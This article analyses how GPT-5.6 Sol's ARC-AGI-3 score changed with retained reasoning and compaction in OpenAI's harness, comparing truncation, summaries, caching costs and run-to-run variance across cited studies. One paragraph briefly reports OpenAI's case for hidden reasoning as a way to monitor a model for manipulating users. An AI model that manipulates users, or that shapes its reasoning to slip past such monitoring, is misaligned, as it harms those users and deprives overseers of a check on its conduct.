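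Lost memory could still have made Opus too confident. Suppose its private reasoning was "the click probably teleports the piece, though the last result doesn't quite fit", but its reply recorded only that a click teleports the piece. On the next turn, Opus would see the theory without the doubt. This is speculation, and it assumes that the harness dropped Opus's private reasoning as it dropped Sol's, which is uncertain because it isn't clear how the different companies' interfaces worked.

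GPT-5.5's behavior fits the memory explanation better. ARC Prize wrote that Opus compressed its observations into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had difficulty compressing them at all. ("Compressing" here means turning observations into a theory, not the API's compaction setting.) In ka59, GPT-5.5 correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but it never committed to this reading. That is what one would expect if each turn began without the previous turn's conclusions.

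But ARC Prize took GPT-5.5's reasoning from the separate run in which the model described its thinking explicitly. If those descriptions were part of its visible replies, the harness would have carried them forward, which would mean GPT-5.5 drifted even with its earlier ideas in its context. ARC Prize's notes on the method don't specify whether they were. The replays of GPT-5.5 are therefore weaker evidence for the memory explanation than they first appear.

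### ARC Prize's reading of Sol's official run

Sol played differently from both earlier models, which often misunderstood what kind of game they were playing. In the notes that Alberto quotes, ARC Prize said Sol scored higher because it "correctly orients itself in a new environment first", not because it executed better.

Alberto doesn't name the game that Sol completed, which was the first full solution by a frontier model that ARC Prize had verified. It was probably one of the 25 public games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 brought the number of public games solved to six by adding five, so one had been solved earlier.

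If that was Sol's only complete public game, most of its 13.3% came from games it left unfinished. One complete game adds at most four points to an average over 25 games. The other nine or so points average about 10% for each of the remaining 24 games. In a game with six levels, a player at human pace gets 4.8% for finishing the first level and 14.3% for finishing the first two. Sol would therefore have stalled after a level or two in a typical unfinished game, although the same average could also come from a few long runs and many early failures. Either way, Sol often made a start and then got stuck, which matches ARC Prize's reading.

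One of ARC Prize's examples, from the game lp85, shows what Sol could do with the memory it had. The player has to keep some pieces out of the way until they are needed. Sol worked this out and wrote that it should park the lower tile one step to the right so that it could move the upper tile without disturbing the lower one. The passage ends with an action, a click at a particular cell, so it looks like a visible reply. If it was, this part of the plan stayed in the record for later turns.

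ARC Prize's account of where Sol succeeded and failed also matches what the harness kept. Understanding the scene depends mostly on the current grid, which Sol received in full on every turn. Carrying out a plan over many moves requires remembering the plan, and Sol could remember only the parts it had written in its replies. Sol also broke down on longer chains of inference, which lose more when the reasoning disappears between moves. But longer chains are harder for any reasoner, so the match is only suggestive.

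The run also cost close to $20,000 at "max" effort, Alberto reports. Working out the game again on each turn would have added to the bill. ARC Prize can't have applied its $10,000 limit per run strictly, because Sol's run cost about twice that and Astra's cheapest run on the withheld games cost $17,332. If any of Sol's games ended because they reached the maximum cost per game that the foundation had announced in June, losing its earlier reasoning would have lowered Sol's score in a second way, because repeating that reasoning used up part of the budget.

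## What does retaining reasoning change?

When reasoning is retained, Sol's context window at the start of each move contains its earlier private thinking, along with the grids and its own replies. The setting works with OpenAI's Responses API but not with the older Chat Completions API.

### How reasoning gets from one request to the next

In Chat Completions, a conversation is a list of messages. The developer adds each of the model's answers to the list before sending the next request. These messages contain the visible reply but not the private reasoning, so the reasoning is lost when the request ends. *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025), a post on OpenAI's developer blog, compares this to a detective who forgets the clues after leaving the room.

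The Responses API returns a list of separate items instead. One item can be the visible message, another a request to use a tool, and another the reasoning, with an identifier but no readable text. Each response also has an ID. If the developer includes that ID in the next request, OpenAI's servers look up the earlier items and put them back into the model's context. Simplified, the two loops for a game look like this:

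```
CHAT COMPLETIONS
messages = [system prompt]
repeat until the game ends:
    add the current grid to messages
    reply = chat_completions(messages)
    add the visible text of reply to messages
    play the action in reply

RESPONSES
last_id = none
repeat until the game ends:
    response = responses(instructions, current grid,
                         previous_response_id = last_id)
    play the action in response
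    last_id = response.id
```

In the first loop, the developer keeps a record of only the visible text. In the second, OpenAI keeps the record, which also includes the reasoning. The second loop resends the instructions each time because the response ID doesn't carry them over, according to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*.

Switching to the Responses API doesn't by itself guarantee that reasoning is retained. A developer can still manage the history by hand and copy only the visible replies, and OpenAI lists dropped reasoning items among the common mistakes. GPT-5.6 uses reasoning from all earlier turns by default, but OpenAI notes that the request must give the model access to the earlier items. Sol could therefore lose its reasoning in a harness that doesn't provide them, despite the default. Each response includes the mode the model used, so a tester can check it.

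By default, models before GPT-5.6 could use their reasoning only until the end of a turn, which can include many tool calls, according to OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* had described reasoning as persisting across turns as well as tool calls. But in June 2026, shortly before GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* still showed a conversation in which the model's reasoning tokens disappeared after each step. So if a harness sent each grid as a new user message, passing the response ID probably wouldn't have helped GPT-5.5 the way it helped Sol.

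### What OpenAI stores and who can read it

OpenAI stores each response for 30 days by default. Developers can also attach responses to a conversation object, which has no such time limit. If they turn storage off, the API returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the developer sends it back with the rest of the history on the next request. For organisations with a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI decrypts the reasoning in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it. This option matters because ARC Prize wants to keep some games secret.

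Developers can't read the reasoning either way, though they can ask for a summary. Coffey and Mital explain that raw reasoning can contain false or harmful statements that the model would leave out of its answer, and that publishing it would carry competitive risks for OpenAI. They also quote the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that hidden reasoning could let OpenAI monitor a model for signs that it was manipulating users. He argued that this would work only if OpenAI didn't train the model to make its thoughts presentable.

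A model can reuse reasoning only from models in its own family. Sol can continue from reasoning written by the smaller Luna, but not from GPT-5.5's. Since GPT-6.2, OpenAI has also removed a reasoning item if the developer has edited the history before it, so developers whose harness rewrites old observations can lose reasoning unintentionally.

### Three moves with and without earlier reasoning

The table continues the cd82 example from the previous section, in which Sol plans to turn the container twice and then pour but writes only "ACTION3 turns the container. ACTION3" in its reply. The example is invented for illustration.

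| Move | Harness drops the reasoning | API retains the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Sol works out what ACTION3 and ACTION5 do, guesses that the pattern in the corner is the target, and plans two turns and a pour. It plays ACTION3. | The same. |
| 8 | Sol knows from its note that ACTION3 turns the container. It has to work out again what ACTION5 does, what the corner pattern is for and how far to turn. | Sol checks that the container has turned as expected and plays ACTION3 again. |
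| 9 | Sol has to work out the same things, and also whether the container already points the right way. It might pour, turn a third time or test another action. | Sol sees that both turns are done and plays ACTION5. |

If the paint lands in the wrong place, retaining the reasoning also matters at move 10, because Sol can use it to compare the result with what it expected and identify which assumption to doubt. Without it, Sol sees a misplaced patch of paint and may not infer that the pour was an attempt to copy the corner pattern.

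OpenAI reported that when Sol retained its reasoning, it used less reasoning on each move because it could start from what it had already worked out. OpenAI also reported that Sol learned more as a game went on and kept to a coherent strategy. The company gave no separate numbers for either change, and the sixfold drop in output tokens it reported includes the effect of compaction.

Only the second change affects the score directly, because a model that keeps changing its plan wastes actions. Even a reliable model has trouble sticking to a plan that it must work out again on every move. Suppose Sol started afresh on each move and had an independent 95% chance of arriving at the same plan. Its chance of following one plan for 20 moves in a row would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

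### Why a model may depend on its old reasoning

In its August guide for developers, OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 "end-to-end" with both retained reasoning and compaction. In such training, a plan the model makes on one turn is still in its context on the next, so the model can learn to build on it. A harness that drops the reasoning gives the model a list of moves without the reasons for them, a kind of conversation that was rare or absent in training.

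OpenAI hasn't published a test of this explanation, which would require a version of Sol trained without its earlier reasoning. But experiments on other models show that losing reasoning hurts some models far more than others. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of using software tools over several turns of conversation. They ran the tasks once with all reasoning kept and once with the reasoning from earlier turns deleted, leaving the actions and their results in place. Baichuan-M2-32B's score fell from 51.8% to 0.5% when its earlier reasoning was deleted. Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size, scored 40.3% with its earlier reasoning and 40.5% without it.

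The three Qwen3 models' scores in the experiment all changed by about three points or less, possibly because these models normally work without their earlier reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) point out in *Computation, Not Memory* that Qwen3's standard chat format removes it from the prompt. This fits OpenAI's explanation, although Li and colleagues didn't test how training affects the results. But *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models did about 2–5% better on the same benchmark's multi-turn tasks when they kept their reasoning.

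Li's experiment deleted reasoning less often than the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did. The models kept their reasoning between tool calls within a turn and lost it only when the next turn began. Each task had two to eight turns. In the official harness, Sol lost its reasoning after every action, in games that can last hundreds of actions.

### Why visible notes are only a partial substitute

Sol could have avoided some of the loss by writing everything important in its replies. But the replies would include only what seemed important at the time. The private reasoning also contains rejected theories, doubts, and the later steps of the plan.

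Mouseli and Moayedi compared the two kinds of memory in a small file-management task. A model had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones, while background events kept switching the locks. Each event identified the file but not its new state, so the model had to work out from the history whether it was locked. In episodes of 16 turns, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 4.6% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it kept only its past commands, and in 4.8% when it also kept its visible replies. With its full reasoning, the rate fell to 1.7%.

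In eight-turn episodes, what the model kept hardly mattered. Its error rate was between 1.4% and 2.3% as long as it reasoned before each command, and 22.8% if it didn't reason at all. When the history is short, a model can work everything out again. ARC-AGI-3 games are much longer, and their rules are harder to infer than the state of a lock.

Old reasoning is also less useful when the work already contains the conclusions. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted all of a DeepSeek model's earlier reasoning as it worked on 80 coding, office, security and web tasks. Its average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8 out of 100, and it used 63% fewer tokens. Nearly all the gain came from the security and web tasks, while the coding score stayed the same.

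The researchers argue that an agent can safely forget its reasoning once the result is in a file, code or tool output. When a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, the agent later had to rethink or replan in 67.3% of cases, compared with 36.2% when the conclusion was also written down elsewhere. By this account, ARC-AGI-3 is close to the worst case for a harness that drops reasoning. The player has no files, and the grid shows where the container is but not what ACTION5 does or what the goal is. The model keeps that knowledge only in its reasoning and its brief notes.

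### What it costs to keep reasoning

Retained reasoning takes up space in the context window. According to OpenAI, a single response can involve anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. With the 175,000-token window that OpenAI used and 4,096 tokens per grid, the number of moves that fit falls quickly, even without counting the visible replies:

| Reasoning tokens per move | Moves that fit in the window |
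|---|---|
| None kept | 42 |
| 1,000 | 34 |
| 5,000 | 19 |
| 20,000 | 7 |

Sol partly offsets this by reasoning less on each move when its earlier reasoning is retained. But the context window still fills up in a long game, and OpenAI's second setting, compaction, addresses that problem.

Developers also pay for the history again on every request, because OpenAI bills all earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input, even if the developer sends only an ID. The sixfold saving in the ARC-AGI-3 experiment is in output tokens, and OpenAI didn't publish the number of input tokens, so the saving in money may be smaller. Caching, which lets the servers reuse work on text they have already processed, reduces the cost of repeated input. In OpenAI's internal tests, the Responses API made 40% to 80% better use of the cache than Chat Completions.

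Retaining reasoning also retains the model's mistakes. Mouseli and Moayedi looked at cases in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and an event then locked it. When the model acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 10 of 75 cases if it couldn't see its old notes and in 31 of 75 if it could. With notes and fresh reasoning, it still did so in 21 cases. The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game don't change like this, but a model's theory about them can be wrong from the start, like Opus 4.7's belief that a click teleported its piece. A model has some chance of dropping such a theory if it starts afresh, but may build on it if it rereads its own argument.

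Keeping reasoning doesn't always help in conversation either. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash had lower average scores on three of four conversational tasks when it kept its earlier reasoning. On the fourth, a bargaining task, its average margin rose from 0.51 to 0.57.

### How large the gains are on other tasks

OpenAI recommended retaining reasoning well before the ARC-AGI-3 experiment. According to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*, OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5 prompting guide reported that the model's score on the retail part of Tau-Bench, a test of customer-service tasks, rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when developers switched to the Responses API and passed along earlier reasoning. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, OpenAI measured a 3% improvement over Chat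 Completions with the same prompt and setup.

Other companies have found larger effects. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, tested its model M2 on five benchmarks with and without its earlier reasoning. Keeping the reasoning raised scores by between 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 23 points on Tau², a successor to Tau-Bench. MiniMax published these figures to persuade developers to keep M2's reasoning, so it had an interest in showing a large difference. ZenML, which collects case studies of AI systems in use, reports that performance fell 30% when the code-editor company Cursor removed an OpenAI Codex model's reasoning. This is a large drop for coding, where files should preserve much of the work. *DeepTool* (2026), an academic paper, reports improvements on all seven of its benchmarks, including 3.2% on a set of mathematics problems.

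The table compares Sol's gain with others for which both scores are available. The BFCL results are from Li and colleagues.

| Model and benchmark | Reasoning dropped | Reasoning kept | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public set (also with compaction) | 13.3 | 38.3 | +25.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5, Tau-Bench Retail | 73.9 | 78.2 | +4.3 | 1.06 |
| MiniMax-M2, Tau² | 64 | 87 | +23 | 1.36 |
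| MiniMax-M2, BrowseComp (web research) | 31.4 | 44.0 | +12.6 | 1.40 |
| MiniMax-M2, SWE-bench Verified | 67.2 | 69.4 | +2.2 | 1.03 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, BFCL | 0.5 | 51.8 | +51.3 | 99 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 2.7 | 19.2 | +16.5 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, BFCL | 40.5 | 40.3 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| R1-Distill-14B, BFCL | 4.9 | 0.9 | −3.9 | 0.2 |

Sol gained 25 points, about six times GPT-5's gain on Tau-Bench but close to M2's on Tau². The ratio of 2.9 makes Sol's gain look more exceptional than it is, because Sol started at 13.3% and a model that starts at 74% can't triple its score. Compaction also contributed an unknown share of Sol's gain, whereas the other rows are meant to show the effect of retaining reasoning alone.

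Discarding earlier reasoning can also make a model take more actions, which lowers its score on ARC-AGI-3 but not on most of these benchmarks. On one BFCL task, Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B finished in 6 tool calls with its earlier reasoning and in 410 without it. The checker counted both runs as successes. If the task had been an ARC-AGI-3 level with a human baseline of six actions, ARC Prize would have stopped the second run after 30 actions and given it a zero.

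## What does compaction change?

When Sol's context window fills, compaction replaces the record of the earlier part of the game with a shorter version, whereas the official harness dropped the oldest messages.

### What happens at the threshold

A developer turns compaction on by adding a threshold, in tokens, to an ordinary Responses API request. OpenAI's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, uses 200,000 in its example and describes these steps:

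1. The developer sends requests as usual.
2. If the conversation crosses the threshold, OpenAI's servers run a compaction pass while they are producing the response.
3. The pass creates a "compaction item", which the API returns along with the rest of the response.
4. The servers remove older context, and the model continues from the item.

In a game, the harness doesn't need to do anything differently after compaction. If it uses response IDs, it sends only the new grid, and the servers supply the compaction item. If it keeps the history itself, it adds the compaction item and can delete everything before it.

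OpenAI encrypts the item, so developers can't read it. The guide says only that it carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens. In its July post, OpenAI describes the process as summarizing the conversation and continuing. If compaction lost a rule that Sol had learned, an outside researcher could tell only from how Sol played afterwards.

Developers can also choose when to compact, for example between two levels of a game. OpenAI's current guide describes two ways to do this. Developers can add a trigger to the end of a request, or they can send the whole history to a separate service that returns a new context window. That window can include some of the original messages as well as the compaction item.

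Anthropic gives developers more control over the result of compaction. According to its *Compaction overview*, its model Claude writes the summary, and developers can replace the default instructions for it and keep the most recent turns word for word.

### A rule learned at action 10 and needed at action 200

Suppose a model playing an invented game learns at action 10 that touching a grey tile swaps two pieces, and doesn't meet another grey tile until action 200. Each turn takes about 5,000 tokens, with 4,096 for the grid and about 900 for the model's reasoning and reply. A 175,000-token window holds about 35 turns.

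| Method | What the model can see at action 200 | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling truncation | The last 35 turns | It disappears at about action 45. |
| Deleting old observations only | Reasoning and replies from earlier turns, and the last ten grids | It survives in the reasoning from turn 10 as long as all the text fits. |
| Notes the model writes itself | The last 35 turns, with any notes in them | It survives if the model keeps copying it into new notes. |
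| Compaction | A short version of the first 171 turns, and the later turns in full | It survives if every compaction keeps it. |

Deleting old observations slows the growth of the history but doesn't stop it. If each turn adds 900 tokens of text and the harness keeps the last ten grids, the window fills at about action 149, and the harness needs a second method. With fewer than about 670 tokens of text per turn, everything would fit until action 200. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a similar feature that clears old tool results. A harness could use this feature if it sent each grid as a tool result.

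With notes, the model has to recognize at action 10 that the rule is worth writing down. If the harness truncates notes along with everything else, as the official one did, the model also has to copy the rule at least every 35 turns, which means at least five times by action 200. If a harness stored notes separately, the model would have to write the rule down only once.

Suppose the short version takes up 5,000 tokens. The window fills after about actions 35, 69, 103, 137 and 171. At the first compaction, turn 10 is still in the window in full. Each later compaction works from the previous short version, so a rule that it drops is lost unless the player rediscovers it. If each compaction keeps the rule with probability $p$, independently of the others, the rule reaches action 200 with probability $p^5$, which is 77% for $p = 0.95$ and 59% for $p = 0.9$. Nobody has published the real probability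 for Sol, and compaction is probably more likely to keep a rule that the player uses often than one about a tile it hasn't seen for a hundred moves.

The example assumes that the API retains reasoning. If the harness discarded reasoning after every action, a rule that appeared only there would be lost before the first compaction, which could summarize only the grids and the brief replies. The benefit of compaction therefore depends partly on the setting that retains reasoning.

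### OpenAI's objections to rolling truncation

OpenAI said it replaced rolling truncation because truncation makes the model lose its earlier observations and actions, as it does at action 45 in the example, and play much of the game with a nearly full window. Each compaction nearly empties the window, so over the example's 200 actions it contains an average of about 90,000 tokens, compared with about 160,000 with truncation.

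OpenAI reported, again without separate figures, that Sol was better at retaining what it had learned over longer runs when compaction was on, and scored higher with fewer output tokens.

Other research supports the first objection more clearly than the second. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking summaries, does cite reported accuracy losses of between 13.9% and 85% as a model's input grows, even when all the relevant information is still there. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested tasks of up to 32 steps with the normal history, with a compressed history and with irrelevant padding added. Padding lowered the success rate at every length, but only compression made success fall significantly faster as tasks got longer. Each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the normal history and by about half with the compressed one. The paper concludes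 that the number of dependent steps causes the decline, and warns that simple truncation is likely to backfire. A shorter context is therefore no advantage in itself if it leaves out something the model needs.

### Why 175,000 tokens is close to 175,000 characters

OpenAI's version limited the history to 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI treats the two limits as similar because most of the text in a game consists of grids, where each character takes one token. In ordinary English, a token averages about four characters, so the token limit would allow about four times as much text.

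A turn with a 4,096-character grid and a 400-character note takes up 4,496 characters, or about 4,200 tokens, so the history could hold 38 such turns under the official limit and 41 under OpenAI's. Retained reasoning also counts towards OpenAI's limit, and it can take up more space than those three extra turns. Measuring the limit in tokens instead of characters is therefore unlikely to explain much of Sol's higher score.

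### How each method affects prompt caching

Prompt caching covers only the text from the start of the prompt up to the first change. OpenAI's caching guide lists truncation and compaction as things that can reset the cache. With the default storage time of at least 30 minutes, GPT-5.6 input costs 1.25 times the normal price when it is first cached and 0.1 times on each reuse.

With rolling truncation, once the window is full, the harness removes the oldest turn before every request. That turn comes right after the system prompt, so everything after the system prompt moves and the servers can't reuse it. The system prompt is probably too short to be cached, since OpenAI's servers cache only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. The table applies these prices to the invented game.

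| Request | Reused tokens | New tokens | Cost, in normal input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a turn to a nearly full window | 170,000 | 5,000 | 23,250 |
| Full window with rolling truncation | 0 | 175,000 | 218,750 |
| First turn after compaction | 0 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
| Deleting all but the last ten grids, at action 100 | about 81,000 | about 50,000 | about 70,600 |

Compaction also breaks the match, but only five times in the example, and each time the new prompt is short. Over 200 actions, the input costs as much as about 37 million normal tokens with truncation and about 3 million with compaction. A harness that truncates could avoid much of this cost by dropping many old turns at once, because the start of the prompt would then stay the same until the next cut.

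Deleting old grids preserves only part of the cache, because the first change in the prompt is always about ten turns back. Notes don't disturb the cache if the model adds them to its replies. But if the harness keeps a single set of notes at the top of the prompt, every edit makes the servers process the rest of the prompt again.

ARC Prize spent $26,000 testing GPT-6 Astra with the Standard harness and $19,000 with the Provider Adapter harness, a saving of 27%. The saving can't be attributed to compaction or caching alone, because the Provider Adapter harness also retained reasoning, and the total bill includes output tokens, whose price caching doesn't reduce.

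### How summaries compare with simpler methods on other tasks

For agents that write software, summaries have shown little advantage over hiding old tool outputs. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. One version replaced tool outputs more than ten turns old with a placeholder and kept all the model's reasoning and actions. The other had a model summarize 21 turns at a time and kept the last ten turns in full. The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved.

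| Model | Full history | Old observations hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 |

Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The exception is Gemini with thinking turned on, which did significantly worse with either method than with its full history, and did worst with summaries. Both methods cut costs by 41% to 58% for every model except Qwen3-32B with thinking.

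Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini without thinking took an average of 52 turns with summaries and 44 with old observations hidden, a difference of 18%. The researchers suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. If a player on ARC-AGI-3 needed 18% more actions to finish a level, its score for the level would fall by 28%.

The cheapest method hid old observations first and summarized 43 turns at a time instead of 21, so it wrote summaries less often. In a test on 50 problems, it cost 7% less than hiding observations alone and 11% less than summarizing alone.

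Tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in these agents' turns, close to the grid's share in the invented game. But a coding agent can reopen a file if it needs a deleted output, whereas a player can't look at an old grid again, and repeating an experiment uses up actions.

Studies of search agents suggest that old observations matter less than old reasoning. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid all but the last five sets of search results. The effect ranged from a gain of 11.7 percentage points to a loss of 4.8, and models that already did well with the full history usually gained little. In three setups, about 54% of the models' attention to earlier text went to their own reasoning and 26% to observations, although observations made up most of the text. If Sol works similarly, the official harness discarded the more useful reasoning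 and kept the less useful observations. Sol wasn't among the models tested, though, and the agents in the study could reopen old pages.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries with truncation, which drops the oldest messages. The agent carried out 147 tasks in simulated apps. With limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, truncation did as well as summaries or slightly better. Summaries did clearly better only at the tightest limit, where the agent solved 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with truncation. Both methods did worse than keeping the full history.

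This result is evidence against the claim that compaction generally beats truncation. But the agent could ask the apps again for anything it had lost. The researchers expected summaries to do better where truncation removes facts permanently, which is closer to the situation in ARC-AGI-3.

### When compaction loses information that matters

Even good models lose a lot of useful information when they summarize an agent's work. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway through, had one of 12 models summarize the history in about a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue from the summary. The agent then finished only 56.7% of the tasks on average. It finished 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12, and 59.5% with Sol's.

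These figures don't measure OpenAI's compaction setting. Sol wrote readable, fixed-length summaries for a different model to use. In OpenAI's test, it continued from its own encrypted compaction item. The agent also had no more actions left than the original run had needed, so the strict limit may have caused some of the failures.

The benchmark shows that a summary matters most when the information the agent needs is only in the history. For coding tasks, success rose from 64.0% when the researchers interrupted the run a quarter of the way through to 86.1% when they interrupted it three quarters of the way through, because the agent's earlier work was already in the files. For web searches, success fell from 52.9% to 34.6%, because the evidence was only in the history. An ARC-AGI-3 game is more like the searches, because a rule about a grey tile exists only in the history until the player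 meets another grey tile.

When a summary leaves something out, the agent tends to repeat work. Chen and colleagues found repeated work 18 percentage points more often in failed runs where the summary omitted something critical. *T1* (2026) describes an extreme case from training an agent, in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed and the agent continued with a short fragment of its history. The average run grew from 22 turns to 30. On ARC-AGI-3, a player that has to test the grey tile again loses points even if it gets the right answer.

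Summaries can also present a guess as a fact. Chen and colleagues found this error in 57% of the runs in which the agent stopped too early. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains that after compaction, an agent can't tell its own plans from what it observed. In a game, "the click may have teleported the piece" could become "clicks teleport pieces", and the agent would no longer have the grids that contradicted it. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that such errors can't be detected from the summary alone.

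The timing of compaction also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that compacting on a fixed schedule often interrupts a subtask and erases details the model still needs, while waiting until the window is nearly full leaves outdated or wrong text in place for many steps. OpenAI's threshold is based on the number of tokens, so compaction could happen halfway through a plan to move several pieces. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that when coding tools compress the newest messages as heavily as the old ones, the agent has to rediscover what it just learned.

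Training may reduce these losses. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes training a model both to do the task and to write its own summaries, and finds that success depends on their quality. Because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 with compaction, Sol may be better at continuing from its own compacted history than the models in most of these studies.

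## How strong is the evidence that the settings caused the gain?

GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort scored 13.3% on the 25 public games in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's own version of it, which was built on the Responses API. The model and games were the same in both runs, so they can't explain the 25-point gain. But OpenAI changed more than the two settings, and any other difference between the runs could have contributed.

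OpenAI published no separate score for either setting. The caption on the company's chart, as reproduced in The Decoder, compares the official harness with one with both settings on. OpenAI describes compaction as "the next improvement" after retained reasoning and reports that it led to a higher score, so the company probably has a score for retained reasoning alone. Without that score, outsiders can't divide the gain between the two settings.

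Even that score would answer only part of the question, because the benefit of compaction may depend on whether the API retains reasoning. Measuring this would take four runs: one with neither setting, one with each setting alone, and one with both. OpenAI has published the results with neither setting and with both.

### What else differed between the two runs

| | Official harness (13.3%) | OpenAI's version (38.3%) |
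|---|---|---|
| Earlier private reasoning | Discarded after each action | Retained |
| History over the limit | Oldest messages dropped | Compacted |
| Size limit | 175,000 characters | 175,000 tokens |
| API | Not documented | Responses API |
| Prompt | Invites the model to leave itself notes | Not reported |
| Limits on actions, time and cost | ARC Prize's own | Not reported |
| Number of runs | One, under ARC Prize's usual policy | Not reported |
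| Spread between runs | Unknown | Not reported |
| Results per game | Replays on ARC Prize's site | One game, in a video |

The 13.3% also seems to come from ARC Prize's test of Sol in July, not from a new run by OpenAI. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an MIT paper on a harness that shows games to a model as pictures, cites both ARC Prize's results page and OpenAI's post for this score. If ARC Prize did produce it, the two scores being compared come from different organisations at different times, and OpenAI may not have applied the same limits as ARC Prize.

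Different limits would probably explain only a few points of the gain. When Han and colleagues relaxed ARC Prize's limits and let Sol take up to 2,000 actions per game, its score rose from 47.3% to 51.7%.

Han and colleagues got the 47.3% by changing the official implementation to send Sol a picture of each grid instead of text. That one change raised its score by more than OpenAI's two settings did. It can't explain OpenAI's result, because OpenAI's version still sent text. But it shows that Sol's score is very sensitive to details of the harness, so the gaps in OpenAI's description matter.

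Pictures may have helped partly by taking up less of Sol's context. Each used about 308 tokens, compared with about 4,000 for a text grid, so more of the game may have fit. In the paper's full harness, where Sol could look up any earlier frame, text did about as well as pictures.

### Could chance explain the gain?

A model that plays the same game twice can get very different scores. *When the harness decides success* reports two runs of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on FT09 with the same setup, which scored 58.2% and 18.1%. Averaging over many games evens out much of this variation. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* reports ten runs of one unchanged harness for Sol on 20 public games. The runs' average scores ranged from 43.4% to 55.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

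If each of OpenAI's two scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of $4.0 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 5.6 points. The reported gain is more than four times that. If, more pessimistically, every game varied as much as FT09 did for Gemini, the standard deviation would be about 8 points. The gain would still be three times as large, so chance alone is a poor explanation.

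It is less certain that the score tripled. If the two scores were each off by four points, in opposite directions, the true ratio between them could be as low as 2.0 or as high as 4.5. Repeating each run once would have narrowed this range considerably.

Sol must also have improved on at least seven of the 25 games, so one or two lucky games can't explain the gain. An average gain of 25 points over 25 games adds up to 625 points, and no game can contribute more than 100. Cd82, the game in OpenAI's video, accounts for at most four of the 25 points. Without results for each game, we can't tell whether Sol improved a little on most games or went from failure to near-complete success on a few, or whether the settings made it worse at any.

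OpenAI had an interest in a high score and didn't report how many versions of the harness it tried. If it tried several and published only the best result, the reported gain would overstate the settings' effect. This is less of a worry than with a harness built for the benchmark, because OpenAI already used both settings in its own products and neither contains information about the games.

### Attempts to separate the effects

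*When the harness decides success* is the most direct attempt to separate the effects, but it tested Gemini 3.8 Flash rather than GPT-5.6. It moved between ARC Prize's Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses in steps, with the model playing four public games. The table gives the average score at each step.

| Setup | Invitation to take notes | History over the limit | Earlier private reasoning | Average score |
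|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Oldest turns dropped | Discarded | 9.2% |
| Summaries and notes | Yes | Summarized | Discarded | 63.1% |
| Summaries only | No | Summarized | Discarded | 36.3% |
| Provider Adapter | No | Summarized | Retained | 71.8% |

Replacing truncation with summaries closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses while the model's private reasoning was still missing. Removing the invitation to write notes then lowered the score by 27 points, and retaining the reasoning raised it by about 36. For this model, good notes and summaries together provided most of the benefit of the Provider Adapter harness. If the same were true of Sol, compaction could account for much of OpenAI's gain. A difference in the prompt, which OpenAI didn't describe, could also account for much of it.

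Replacing a single run can change these shares substantially, because each figure comes from one run per game. In the summaries-only setting, the first counted run of FT09 stopped with an error after five of six levels and scored 71.4%. The paper's author then raised the summary length limit and reran the game, and the model scored 18.1%. Using the first score instead lowers the share of the gap closed by retained reasoning from 57% to 35%. The author had also picked games on which the Provider Adapter harness was already known to help a lot.

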